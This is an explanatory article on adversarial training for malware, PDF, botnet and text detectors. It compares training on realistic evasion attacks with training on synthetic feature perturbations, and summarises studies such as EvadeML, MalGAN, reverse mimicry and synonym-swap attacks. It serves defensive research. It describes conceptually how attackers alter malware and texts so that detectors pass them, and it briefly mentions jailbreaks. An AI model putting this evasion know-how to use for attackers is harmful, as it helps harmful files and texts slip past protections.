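# Adversarial training on realistic attacks and on synthetic perturbations: which makes detectors more robust

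## Detectors, adversarial training and what makes an attack realistic

A detector is a machine-learning model that decides whether an input is harmful, fake or otherwise worth flagging. Antivirus products use detectors to find malware (malicious software), publishers to spot machine-written text, and AI companies to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Anyone whose inputs are blocked has a reason to alter them until they get through. Changing a harmful input so that the detector passes it is called an evasion attack.

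Adversarial training is the standard defence. The developer attacks the detector during training and trains it on the attacked inputs with their correct labels, so that the same attacks stop working. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026), a study of Android malware detectors, counts it among the few defences that have consistently held up in experiments. The developer still has to choose between training on realistic attacks and training on synthetic perturbations. A realistic attack is one that a real attacker could carry out and that still achieves what the attacker wants. Synthetic perturbations are artificial changes to the input or to its numerical representation that nobody has checked for either property. They take little effort to make, but researchers have found different answers for different detectors on whether they protect as well as realistic attacks.

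Before a detector scores a file or text, software converts it into numbers called features. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual features of a Windows program: its raw bytes, readable strings such as file names and domain names, facts about its size and layout, and, if an analyst runs it in isolation, the files it touches and the servers it contacts. The detector's model computes a score from these features, and the detector flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs flagged.

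### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the model weights that give the lowest average error on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that search:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is one input as the model receives it, a list of numbers, and $y$ is its correct label, such as "malware". $\delta$ is a change to those numbers, and $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model with weights $\theta$ gets the label of the changed input more badly wrong. The inner maximum is the attack, which uses the change in $S$ that increases the loss most. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over inputs and labels from the data distribution $D$,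 and the outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep the average low. Keeping $y$ fixed when $x$ changes assumes that malware is still malware after any change in $S$, which is false for some choices of $S$.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a neural network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and projects the result back into $S$ if it has left. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

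The objective was attractive because if the loss is small for every change in $S$, then no attack in $S$ works, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This does not cover attacks outside $S$. Most of the disagreement about realism is over what $S$ should contain, which the formula does not specify. For images, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by a small fixed amount. McFadden and colleagues state the same objective for malware and describe $S$ as typically containing the changes that keep a program functioning.

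Researchers use the term "adversarial training" loosely. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi et al., 2022) distinguishes it from two methods that need less computation. Adversarial training proper generates new attacks against the model as its weights change, and on average takes eight to ten times the computation of normal training. Adversarial retraining runs an attack over the training data, adds the attacked copies to the originals and trains the model again on the enlarged set, once or in several rounds. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model normally at first, then on attacked examples only.

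Which procedure a team uses often depends on how much computation its attacks need. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) uses both. It computes PGD changes afresh for every small batch of training data. Altering malware files takes too much computation for that, so the researchers generated them in advance by attacking the undefended detector at three false-positive settings and pooling the files that evaded it. Those files exploit the weaknesses of a detector that starts to change as soon as training begins, which puts the realistic attacks at a disadvantage unrelated to their realism.

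McFadden and colleagues took a middle course with fifteen rounds of retraining. In each round they trained a new automated attacker against the current detector and added its successful files to the training data. With a fixed amount of effort per round, the supply of new successes collapsed after five rounds, so they doubled the attacker's training every five rounds to keep it going. (They call the whole procedure adversarial training.)

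Researchers test whether any of this helped by attacking the finished detector. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that evade the detector, and robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The two don't always add up to 100%, because their denominators can differ. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 malware files before anyone alters them, and an attacker then gets 45 of the remaining 90 through. The attack success rate is 50%, while robust accuracy over all 100 files is 45%. Both measures also depend on how much effort the attacker is allowed. McFadden and colleagues count a success only if it comes within twenty queries to the detector, and an attacker allowed more queries would do at least as well. Neither measure means much without the false positive rate, because a detector that flagged everything would score perfectly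 on both.

### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formalized the difference between changing a real object and changing the numbers a detector computes from it. The problem space contains the objects, such as apps, texts or printed signs, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers. A feature mapping $\varphi$ maps an object $z$ to its features, $\varphi(z)=x$.

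Changing the numbers that represent a digital image changes the image itself, because the numbers are the pixels. With a program, there is usually no direct way to turn changed numbers back into a working file. An Android detector may use ten thousand yes-or-no features, one for each permission, function call or network address that an app might contain. McFadden and colleagues explain that turning a "no" into a "yes" means adding code that really contains the item, while turning a "yes" into a "no" may mean removing something the malware needs. An attack that flips features freely may therefore produce a combination that no working app has. Ling and colleagues add that even when someone finds a file close to the intended numbers, its actual features can differ enough that the detector still flags it.

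Part of the reason is what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Say an attacker wants an app to contain one particular function call. The call needs valid parameters, and the app must import whatever the call depends on, and all of this shows up in the features too. If $\delta^*$ is the change the attacker wanted and $T$ is the series of edits to the real object, the result is

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta,$$

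where $\eta$ collects the side effects. They follow no gradient, so they can push the score in either direction, and for software the attacker generally cannot work them out beforehand.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a valid attack on real objects. The edits must be available to the attacker, who may, for example, be able to add code but not remove it. The object must keep its semantics, so modified malware must still do its job. No general method can decide whether two programs behave alike, so in practice this means passing a suite of tests. The object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the edits must survive preprocessing, the routine cleaning done before data reaches the model, such as compressing an image or removing code that never runs. Attacks often meet some of these conditions and fail others. One attack on speech recognition in their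 comparison survived MP3 compression but failed when the audio was played through the air.

Pierazzi and colleagues altered malware from a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 by adding code from harmless apps, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. Excluding apps on which their software tools crashed, every altered app evaded Drebin, a well-known detector. Every one also evaded a hardened version of Drebin, which spreads its weights so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack did change more features but still succeeded every time, so Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting feature changes overestimates how robust a detector is. More recently, McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker only the verdict "malicious" or "benign" and twenty tries per file. The attack still evaded seven types of Android detector 78.8% of the time on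 average.

### Four things that "realistic" can mean

Studies that compare realistic with synthetic attacks differ in what they mean by "realistic". In the weakest sense, an attack is realistic if the change it makes is feasible. Dyrmishi and colleagues, for example, test a detector of botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers) with an attack that only edits features and doesn't require anyone to send a packet. They count it as realistic because it leaves alone the features that cannot change and keeps the others consistent with one another where they must be.

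A stricter meaning of "realistic" is that the attack still works. For Windows malware, Ling and colleagues divide this into keeping the file format valid, keeping the program able to run, and keeping it malicious. These are separate requirements, since changing a single byte of a program's data can leave the format intact but crash the program, and a program can run without doing the harm its author intended. Ling and colleagues found that, for most published attacks, researchers claim all three properties after only limited checking. The reasonable check is to run the original and altered files in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and compare what they do.

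Then there is adaptation, meaning that the attacker designs or optimises the attack against the particular detector in place. This has little to do with feasibility. PGD on a program's features is completely adaptive, and its product may still correspond to no program at all. (Testing a defence properly depends heavily on adaptation.)

Finally, "realistic" can mean that the example comes from actual attackers. Malware from last year's incidents meets this definition, but its authors were trying to evade last year's detectors. *Phantomware* (2026) instead alters known malware to generate training data for campaigns that have yet to appear, so attackers did not make the resulting files. It keeps altering each file after the first success to get a wider range of variants.

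| Example | Feasible | Still works | Adapted to this detector | From real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD change to a program's features | unchecked | unchecked | yes | no |
| Generated malware variant, tested in a sandbox | yes | yes | if made against it | no |
| Malware from last year's incidents | yes | yes | usually not | yes |
| Jailbreak written by a language model | yes | if the target complies | if made against it | no |

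The jailbreak in the last row causes the most confusion. It is artificial in origin, so a study might well classify it as synthetic data, but its form is entirely realistic because it is ordinary text that anyone could paste into a chat window. A random shift in the numbers a language model uses to represent its input is much more artificial, because no user can type it. A realistic attack, as defined at the start, needs to be feasible and to work. It may or may not be adaptive, and it can have any origin.

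### A detector with two features

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on its features exists within the domain's limits. In principle, a defender could therefore use synthetic training to stop real attacks without building any. The detector would be trained to resist every change in a set $S$ large enough to contain all the feature changes a real attack could cause. This approach can fail, as a small example shows.

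Let $x_1$ be the number of a file's system calls that a malicious payload would need, and $x_2$ the number of harmless text strings in the file. A piece of malware has $(x_1, x_2) = (3, 0)$, and a benign file has $(1, 4)$. The malware's author can add strings freely but cannot reduce $x_1$ without breaking the payload, which makes $x_1$ a conserved feature. A detector that flags any file with $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ classifies both files correctly, since the malware scores 3 and the benign file scores −3.

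Suppose we now train the detector against perturbations of at most 1 per feature. The worst of them moves the malware to $(2, 1)$, which scores 1, so the detector still flags it and training has no error to correct. Most loss functions never reach exactly zero, so the weights may still drift, but if anything they drift towards $x_2$, on which the two files lie further apart. If the malware's author adds five strings, the score falls to −2 and the detector misses the file, though three strings would have been enough.

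A larger limit seems the obvious remedy, and it makes matters worse. With perturbations of at most 3, the malware can land anywhere from 0 to 6 on $x_1$ and from −3 to 3 on $x_2$, negative counts included. One of those points is $(1, 3)$. A linear detector with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $t$ has to flag this point and pass the benign file at $(1, 4)$:

$$w_1 + 3w_2 > t \ge w_1 + 4w_2$$

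That is possible only if $w_2$ is negative, so that harmless strings lower the score. One such detector is "flag if $x_2$ is below 3.5". It withstands every perturbation used in training but fails once an attacker adds four harmless strings. Any other rule with a negative $w_2$ also fails eventually, because the attacker can keep raising $x_2$ without changing $x_1$.

The problem is $(1, 3)$, which represents malware missing two of the three calls it needs. No such malware exists, but to keep flagging it, the detector has to stop using the only useful feature. With a limit of 4, the perturbed malware can have the same feature values as the benign file, and then no detector can tell them apart.

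*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an attempt to retrain Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits with different limits on how much an attack could change each pixel. The limits ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Training failed at limits above 0.3, where the distortion is easy to see. A limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square.

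Suppose instead that $S$ contains what the malware's author can really do, which is add any number of strings. The detector must now flag $(3, 0)$, $(3, 1)$, $(3, 2)$ and so on, so $w_2$ cannot be negative and the detector has to rely on $x_1$. Training leads to a rule such as "flag if $x_1$ is above 2", which the malware's author can no longer evade by adding strings.

Even training on the right direction of attack does not protect a detector against an attacker who goes further in that direction than the training data did. If training stops at ten added strings, the detector may learn to flag files for which $x_1 - 0.1x_2$ is above 1.7. That rule catches the malware with up to twelve added strings but misses it with thirteen or more.

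Researchers call a detector monotonic if adding features can raise its score but never lower it, as with the rule "$x_1$ above 2". *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues for building detectors this way from the start, because an attacker can change almost any feature that comes from inspecting a file without running it by bloating the file. However, Pierazzi and colleagues cite a monotonic detector of Windows malware with many false positives and an average loss of 13% in detection rate. The toy rule also produces false positives, because it flags a harmless program that makes three of the calls, whatever else the program contains.

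### The case for each side

The argument for training on realistic attacks is that the detector will face them in use. *From Testing to Defenses*, a blog post about the research by Dyrmishi and colleagues, points out that if an unrealistic attack breaks a malicious file, the detector can let it through without harm because the file cannot run. Training on such files wastes effort on a threat that does not exist, and a detector that learns to catch them may still miss working malware. Realistic examples also contain side-effect features in the combinations that real files will have. As the toy detector shows, synthetic training can even make a model rely more on features the attacker controls.

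However, realistic attacks take more time and effort. Dyrmishi and colleagues found them between 3.8 and 22,650 times slower than the synthetic ones in their study. For text, swapping words for synonyms took about 0.6 to 0.7 seconds per example, against 0.15 for simple changes to characters. For malware, altering a file while keeping its function took 45.3 seconds, against 0.002 for a PGD change to the features. An hour of computing therefore produces about 80 realistic malware examples or 1.8 million synthetic ones. Somebody also has to design the realistic attack, which takes knowledge of the domain, and researchers have to run malware in isolation to avoid infecting their own machines.

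Synthetic perturbations avoid nearly all the work of producing realistic attacks. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) gives a typical example. For each malicious text, training shifts the text's numerical representation by one gradient step, limited to 25% of the average feature size, and keeps the label "malicious". Training recomputes these shifts for every batch against the current model. This requires no new attack texts, but it is unknown whether any text would produce the shifted representations.

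The other argument for synthetic perturbations is that they are not tied to one attacker's methods. A detector trained on a realistic attack may learn little beyond the changes that particular attack favors. McFadden and colleagues documented this with two attacks that had full access to the detector and could make exactly the same set of changes to Android malware. One attack greedily picks the change that looks best at each step, so it keeps returning to the same few. After the detector had been retrained on this attack's output for fifteen rounds, the attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time. The other attack, which learns sequences of changes by trial and error and was not used in the training, succeeded 62.4% of the time.

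That is good evidence against training on one narrow realistic attack, but weak evidence for synthetic perturbations, because McFadden and colleagues didn't train on any. Variety among realistic attacks did help. When they retrained the detectors on everything the trial-and-error attack produced while it was still learning, that attack's success rate fell to 9.9% and the greedy attack's fell to 16.3%.

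This kind of variety covers only the changes the defender thought of. McFadden and colleagues also retrained detectors on attacks that used half of the available changes, and the trial-and-error attack, limited to the same half, succeeded 8.7% of the time. They then added the other half in steps, without retraining the detectors, and the attack's success rate rose to 91.3% once it could use every change.

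## PDF malware detectors trained on altered features and on working files

One of the first direct comparisons of the two kinds of training used malicious PDF files. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (first posted in 2017, final figures in 2019), Tong, Li and colleagues trained one version of each detector on synthetic perturbations and another on an attack that produces working malware, then attacked both versions. Against the attack used in the realistic training, that training gave clearly better protection for two of the four detectors. Against other attacks, most detectors with realistic training failed, while those with synthetic training largely remained robust.

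### Four detectors and one attack

A PDF file contains objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another in a structure that software can reduce to a tree. Two of the detectors use only this structure. SL2013 has 6,087 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a file contains one of the most common paths through the tree. A file that runs a script on opening, for example, has a path that most harmless files lack. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same thing and has 961 features.

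The other two detectors are variants of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata such as file size, the author's name, and how often and where certain keywords occur. Only 135 of PDFRate's 202 features are public, so Tong and colleagues used a published imitation built on those 135. PDFRate-R uses the features' numerical values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero. All four detectors use the same kind of model, a support vector machine that in effect scores a file by its similarity to stored training examples. Differences between them therefore come from the features and the training.

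The realistic attack was EvadeML, an evolutionary search that Weilin Xu and colleagues had published in 2016. It randomly alters the objects in a malicious PDF, runs each altered copy in a sandbox to check that it still behaves maliciously, and scores it with the detector. It then alters the most promising copies again to produce the next generation. The search ends when the detector classifies a copy that still behaves maliciously as harmless, or after twenty generations. EvadeML can add, delete and swap content, whereas most earlier attacks on PDF detectors could only add it.

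Before any adversarial training, SL2013 caught 16% of the files that EvadeML had altered. (Xu's team had reported 0%, which Tong and colleagues traced to a bug in EvadeML's feature extraction.) Hidost, which its developers had redesigned partly to make evasion harder, caught only 2%, as did PDFRate-R. PDFRate-B caught all the altered files, which surprised Tong and colleagues because it differs from PDFRate-R only in discarding information.

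### Testing a proxy attack

Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors by iterative adversarial retraining. They trained a detector, attacked it, added the altered files to the training data and trained again. They repeated this until the attack found nothing new or they reached a set number of rounds.

Any attack can supply the altered files. EvadeML needs a sandbox run for every candidate file, so Tong and colleagues started it from only 40 malicious PDFs in each round. The synthetic alternative works on the features alone and looks for the list of numbers $x$ that minimises

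$$Q(x) = f(x) + \lambda\, c(x_M, x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the detector's score, which is lower for files that look more harmless, and $x_M$ is the feature list of the original malware. The term $c$ is the squared distance between the two lists, which for yes-or-no features is the number of features changed. A small $\lambda$ penalizes changes less and so represents a stronger attacker. The search works only on feature lists and never builds a file. It adjusts one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change improves the result, and repeats this from several random starting points.

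Tong and colleagues used this set-up to answer two questions. The first, which they call validation, is whether the synthetic attack is a good stand-in for a particular real attack. They hardened a detector on the synthetic attack, ran EvadeML afresh against it, and compared the result with that of a detector hardened on EvadeML. They needed a fresh run because old EvadeML files exploit the weaknesses of an older detector. Validation favours realistic training, because the detector hardened on EvadeML is tested against the same attack it was trained on. The second question, generalisation, is whether a detector hardened on one attack resists a range of different attacks.

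The table shows robust accuracy against new runs of EvadeML on 100 malicious files that were not used in retraining, so each percentage point is one file.

| Detector | No hardening | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature changes | Retrained on feature changes, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 96% | 100% | not defined |
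| PDFRate-B | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Plain feature-space training made the two structure-based detectors only partly robust. EvadeML still got 38 of 100 files past SL2013 and 30 past Hidost. Training on EvadeML made them almost completely robust to the attack, but SL2013 went through ten rounds, and the attack began to fail noticeably only after the sixth.

Assuming a stronger attacker did not fix the shortfall either. When Tong and colleagues cut $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.005, SL2013 became slightly more robust but substantially worse at classifying ordinary files.

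With PDFRate-R, feature-space training did as well as training on EvadeML, or marginally better, but it made the detector worse on ordinary files. Tong and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUC of PDFRate-R was above 99.99% after training on EvadeML and slightly below 99% after feature-space training, with most of the loss at the low false positive rates that a working detector needs. They conclude only that the choice of features matters a great deal, and don't identify which property of the content features made the synthetic attack a good proxy.

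### Conserved features

An unrestricted search over features can make malware look harmless by deleting what makes it malicious. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on the kind of features Hidost uses, then tested them with a gradient attack that could change any feature. The networks' average robust accuracy was 0.62% against the altered features, but 94.25% once these were turned back into PDF files, because the attack had often broken the malware. Another attack, on monotonic detectors, succeeded on all 3,416 test files with at most 15 feature changes each, but none of the rebuilt files was still malicious because the attack had removed the exploit.

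A detector retrained on such lists has to flag "malware" that has no payload, like the impossible file at $(1, 3)$ in the two-feature example. Tong and colleagues therefore looked for the features that malware needs to function and prevented the search from changing them.

To find these conserved features, they deleted one object at a time from each malicious file and ran what was left in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour continued, the object's path was not conserved. If it stopped, they put an object from a harmless file in the same place and tested again, counting the path as conserved only if the malware still failed to work. Because a path may be essential in only some files, they merged the lists from different files and dropped any path that was dispensable at least three times as often as it was essential.

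This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. About half of them involve JavaScript. Others, such as the path to a document's pages, can be just as common in harmless files, so ordinary statistical selection misses them. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to pick the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. The method included all eight conserved features only when it kept 510 features.

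The change to the synthetic attack is a single constraint, where $S$ is now the set of conserved features:

$$x_i = x_{M,i} \quad \text{for all } i \in S.$$

With this constraint, the search can lower the score only through features that an attacker might plausibly change. Retraining then teaches the detector to keep flagging a file that contains the parts that carry out an attack, whatever else is in the file. Robust accuracy rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. PDFRate-B was already at 100%, but it lost less accuracy on ordinary files than it had with the unconstrained search.

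These perturbations are still synthetic, since nobody checks that a working PDF could have the resulting features. They do incorporate one fact about real malware that took a sandbox to establish, but the sandbox work happens only once, before training, rather than for every candidate in every round.

Conserved features are much less useful alone. A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features stopped EvadeML every time, but when Tong and colleagues set it to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware. A detector with a single feature, the presence of JavaScript, also stopped EvadeML but missed 14% of ordinary malware. All 100 test files evidently depended on JavaScript, so the experiment provides little evidence about the 14% of malware in the collection that does not.

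It is also unclear how complete the list of conserved features has to be. Tong and colleagues repeated the training, fixing only the JavaScript features, as a human expert might have chosen to do. SL2013 improved from 87% to 100%, but Hidost dropped from 100% to 53%, below the 70% it had reached with no features fixed.

### Attacks that the detectors had not trained on

To test generalisation, Tong and colleagues ran five more attacks, none of which they had used in training.

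Mimicry makes a malicious PDF resemble a chosen harmless one. An enhanced version, Mimicry+, imitates the files that the detector considers most harmless. Both attacks apply only to PDFRate. Mimicry had little effect on PDFRate-R trained on EvadeML, but Mimicry+ largely evaded it. The versions trained in feature space stayed robust.

MalGAN uses a neural network to learn which features to add to malware, and works only against detectors that use yes-or-no features. Most of the detectors that had resisted EvadeML fell to 0% against MalGAN, while those trained on feature changes with conserved features fixed stayed at 100%. MalGAN is the least realistic of the five attacks because Tong and colleagues did not turn its output into PDF files. They counted it as realistic because an attacker can add the corresponding objects to a PDF. It may also favour feature-space training, since it works directly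 on the same features as the synthetic search.

Reverse mimicry instead starts with a harmless document and hides a malicious script in it. It defeated most of the detectors trained on EvadeML. A fair number of its files also evaded detectors that used only conserved features, because the attack puts the script under paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not record. The Hidost version trained with conserved features held fixed caught nearly 20% more of these files than the version that used only those features.

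Finally, Tong and colleagues wrote a custom attack that uses a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction to hide the conserved features from the detector. A detector that relied only on those features caught none of the attack files, and PDFRate-R trained on EvadeML caught 30%. Both PDFRate variants caught all of the files after plain feature-space training, and PDFRate-B caught 98% when trained with the conserved features fixed.

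The 98% is odd because the attack had hidden the features that the training treated as fixed. Tong and colleagues also call the result surprising and do not explain it. Feature-space retraining may scatter invented malware so widely around the feature space that the detector passes only files close to familiar harmless ones. Such a detector would stop many kinds of attack, including unforeseen ones, but it would also flag unfamiliar harmless files.

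### Did the detectors learn EvadeML's habits?

The collapse probably happened because training on one attack teaches a detector the patterns specific to that attack. EvadeML takes the content it inserts from a fixed set of harmless files, and it begins new searches from sequences of edits that worked before. Running it for more generations hardly improved its results against the SL2013 trained on it, yet MalGAN, which can only add features, evaded most of the same group of detectors. So these detectors had apparently learned to disregard certain insertions but were still vulnerable to others.

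In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) explain why insertion is such a general weakness. Linear detectors and simple neural networks of this type add up the contributions of all the features present, so enough harmless content outweighs malicious content that is still there. They cite an earlier attack on PDFRate that inserted content and cut the detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Support vector machines like SL2013's combine features differently, but added features can still move a file away from the malware the detector has stored. Retraining on one set of inserted material fixes the problem for that material.

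However, the experiment doesn't isolate habits as the cause. The clearest problem is PDFRate-B, which resisted EvadeML from the start. Its "EvadeML-trained" version is therefore the original detector, and its failures against other attacks show what happens without adversarial training.

The amount of training also differed. Tong and colleagues say they limited the starting files to 40 only for EvadeML, so feature-space retraining apparently started from all 5,586 malicious training files, about 140 times as many. EvadeML also stops at the first altered file that evades the detector, whereas the synthetic search continues towards the most harmless-looking version it can find. The synthetic examples were therefore probably both more numerous and stronger, and either difference could have produced wider protection. A fairer comparison would run EvadeML from as many files, with varied material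 to insert, and let it continue past its first success.

The Android experiments by McFadden and colleagues are better evidence for the habits explanation. Detectors trained on a greedy attack remained vulnerable to another attack that could make the same changes. But the training that protected against both attacks was also realistic, so the vulnerability seems more likely to come from a narrow search than from realism.

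Synthetic training can also fail to generalise. Chen and colleagues retrained a neural network on PDFs in which they had added or deleted whole branches of the object tree. These changes respect the file's structure but were made without searching for the detector's weaknesses. The retrained network caught none of the files in a reverse mimicry attack, and a strengthened version of EvadeML eventually got every file past it.

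### Later tests of the hardened detector

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, tested the Hidost model that Tong and colleagues had trained with conserved features fixed and then released. They measured an AUC of 0.9984, close to the original 0.9982, but the model also flagged 4.96% of the harmless files in the collection that Tong and colleagues had used. Both results are possible because AUC averages over all thresholds, while a detector in use has a single threshold. At that rate, an organisation that receives 10,000 harmless PDFs a day would get about 500 false alarms.

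Hardening probably accounts for most of that. An ordinary neural network that Chen and colleagues trained on similar features from the same collection had a false positive rate of 0.07%. Other attempts at hardening have raised the rate far more. Chen and colleagues cite a retraining experiment by Xu's group on this collection in which it rose to as much as 85%. Tong and colleagues mostly report AUC and robust accuracy and do not compare their detectors at the same false positive rate, so some of the robustness in their results may come from detectors flagging more files of every kind.

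The hardened Hidost had a false positive rate of 12.59% on newer harmless files. Liu and colleagues also tested detectors with no adversarial training, and one of those flagged 11.98% of the files. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from changes in PDF files over the years, rather than from hardening that made Hidost flag whatever is unfamiliar.

Liu and colleagues also attacked the model. It classified 94% of inputs correctly under a gradient attack and 71% under an evolutionary one, but both attacks flip features with no check that the result is a working file. Their reverse mimicry test is more relevant because they confirmed in a sandbox that the files behaved maliciously, and the model caught only slightly more than half of them. They did not rerun EvadeML, so this is a partial replication, and they were promoting a rival detector that caught every reverse mimicry file.

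Chen and colleagues tested two other methods against reverse mimicry and also found that each caught about half of the files. A monotonic detector caught 48.8%, and a neural network caught 50.8% after verified training, which computes an upper limit on the worst-case loss instead of searching for bad cases with an attack. Chen and colleagues ran both on the same 250 files and Liu and colleagues used others, so the agreement between the two studies may be a coincidence. But all three detectors use structural paths as features, and if a script sits under a path that the detector doesn't record, training cannot add the script to the detector's input. Liu and colleagues' own detector represents the content of each object and the references between objects, and they argue that better features matter more than further retraining.

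Chen and colleagues also devised an adaptive attack that moves the exploit to a different trigger. Malware stops working if an attacker only deletes the object that triggers the exploit, but it may keep working after such a move. A feature counts as conserved if changing it alone breaks the malware, whereas the move changes two features together. Training that fixes every conserved feature at its original value therefore leaves out these moves. The attack reduced a monotonic detector's robust accuracy to zero with at most ten feature changes per file. Chen and colleagues did not try it on the detectors that Tong and colleagues had hardened.

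## Text classifiers, botnet detectors and malware detectors under one protocol

The PDF experiments covered one file format and mostly one kind of model. Dyrmishi and colleagues studied the same question on three unrelated tasks. Training on synthetic perturbations completely protected botnet detectors against a realistic attack, helped text classifiers a little, and barely helped a Windows malware detector.

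In each domain, the researchers hardened one copy of a model on a synthetic attack and another on a realistic attack, using equal numbers of attacked examples. They then tested both copies against the realistic attack. They were considering a defender who does not have the attacker's method or cannot practically run it thousands of times. The set-up favours realistic training, as does the validation test by Tong and colleagues.

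| Domain | Model | Realistic attack | Synthetic attack | Hardening method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DistilBERT, a small language model | TextFooler, PWWS (synonyms) | DeepWordBug (character edits) | adversarial fine-tuning |
| Botnet traffic | neural network | FENCE (consistent feature changes) | PGD | adversarial training |
| Windows malware | random forest | AIMED (altered files that still work) | PGD, MoEvA2 | adversarial retraining |

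The hardening method differs between domains because Dyrmishi and colleagues kept the one that earlier researchers had used against each realistic attack. They chose the domains partly for convenience, since they needed public data and public code for a realistic attack, and few domains offer both. When several attacks were available, they tended to choose the fastest.

### Character edits and synonyms

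The text models classified Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative, AG News articles into four subjects, and tweets as offensive or inoffensive. Only the tweet task resembles what a detector usually does.

DeepWordBug changes characters in the words that influence the model most, so "poorly executed comedy" might become "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces influential words with near-synonyms and might produce "faintly executed comedy". PWWS also swaps in synonyms but selects them differently. Dyrmishi and colleagues used PWWS as a held-out attack, only for testing. They trained each hardened model for one pass over the ordinary training data and then for four rounds on attacked texts. The table shows the share of texts that each model classified correctly without an attack, under TextFooler and under PWWS.

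| Dataset | Tested on | No hardening | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | ordinary texts | 83.68% | 83.40% | 80.49% |
| | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | ordinary texts | 81.04% | 77.11% | 78.47% |
| | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
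| AG News | ordinary texts | 89.60% | 89.80% | 89.90% |
| | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

Training on TextFooler gave the higher robust accuracy in every comparison, but its relative lead over training on character edits was larger when TextFooler was also the test attack. In that test, training on character edits gave 31% of the improvement from TextFooler training on Rotten Tomatoes, 24% on the tweets and 12% on AG News. Against PWWS, the shares were 48%, 36% and 56%. Some of the lead therefore comes from testing a model on the attack it trained on. PWWS is not a neutral test either, because it swaps synonyms as TextFooler does. Dyrmishi and colleagues do not report how the TextFooler-trained models performed against character edits, so it is unclear whether training on synonym swaps protects against misspellings any better than training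 on misspellings protects against synonym swaps.

None of these models is robust in absolute terms, since even the one with the highest robust accuracy in the table misclassifies more than half of the attacked texts. Running the DeepWordBug training for 20 rounds instead of five, with about four times as many attacked texts, made robust accuracy fluctuate but never raised it to the level of TextFooler training.

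### Were the synonym attacks realistic?

Dyrmishi and colleagues took their standard of realism from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that an attack on text should keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original wording and not look suspicious. They checked their own attacks by correcting the attacked texts with a proofreading program, which removed 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.31% of the TextFooler ones.

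That justifies running a spelling checker in front of a text classifier, but it is weak evidence that character edits are unrealistic. Anyone can type a misspelt word, and most readers will understand it. Morris and colleagues themselves list character edits as designed to meet every condition except grammaticality. A misspelt insult that gets past a filter with no spelling checker and still insults its target is a feasible and successful attack.

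Synonym attacks, however, often fail to meet the conditions set for them. Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes had preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28, below the 4 that they considered necessary. In one example, TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick". In half of the altered texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. When Morris and colleagues tightened the attack until its output met human standards, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

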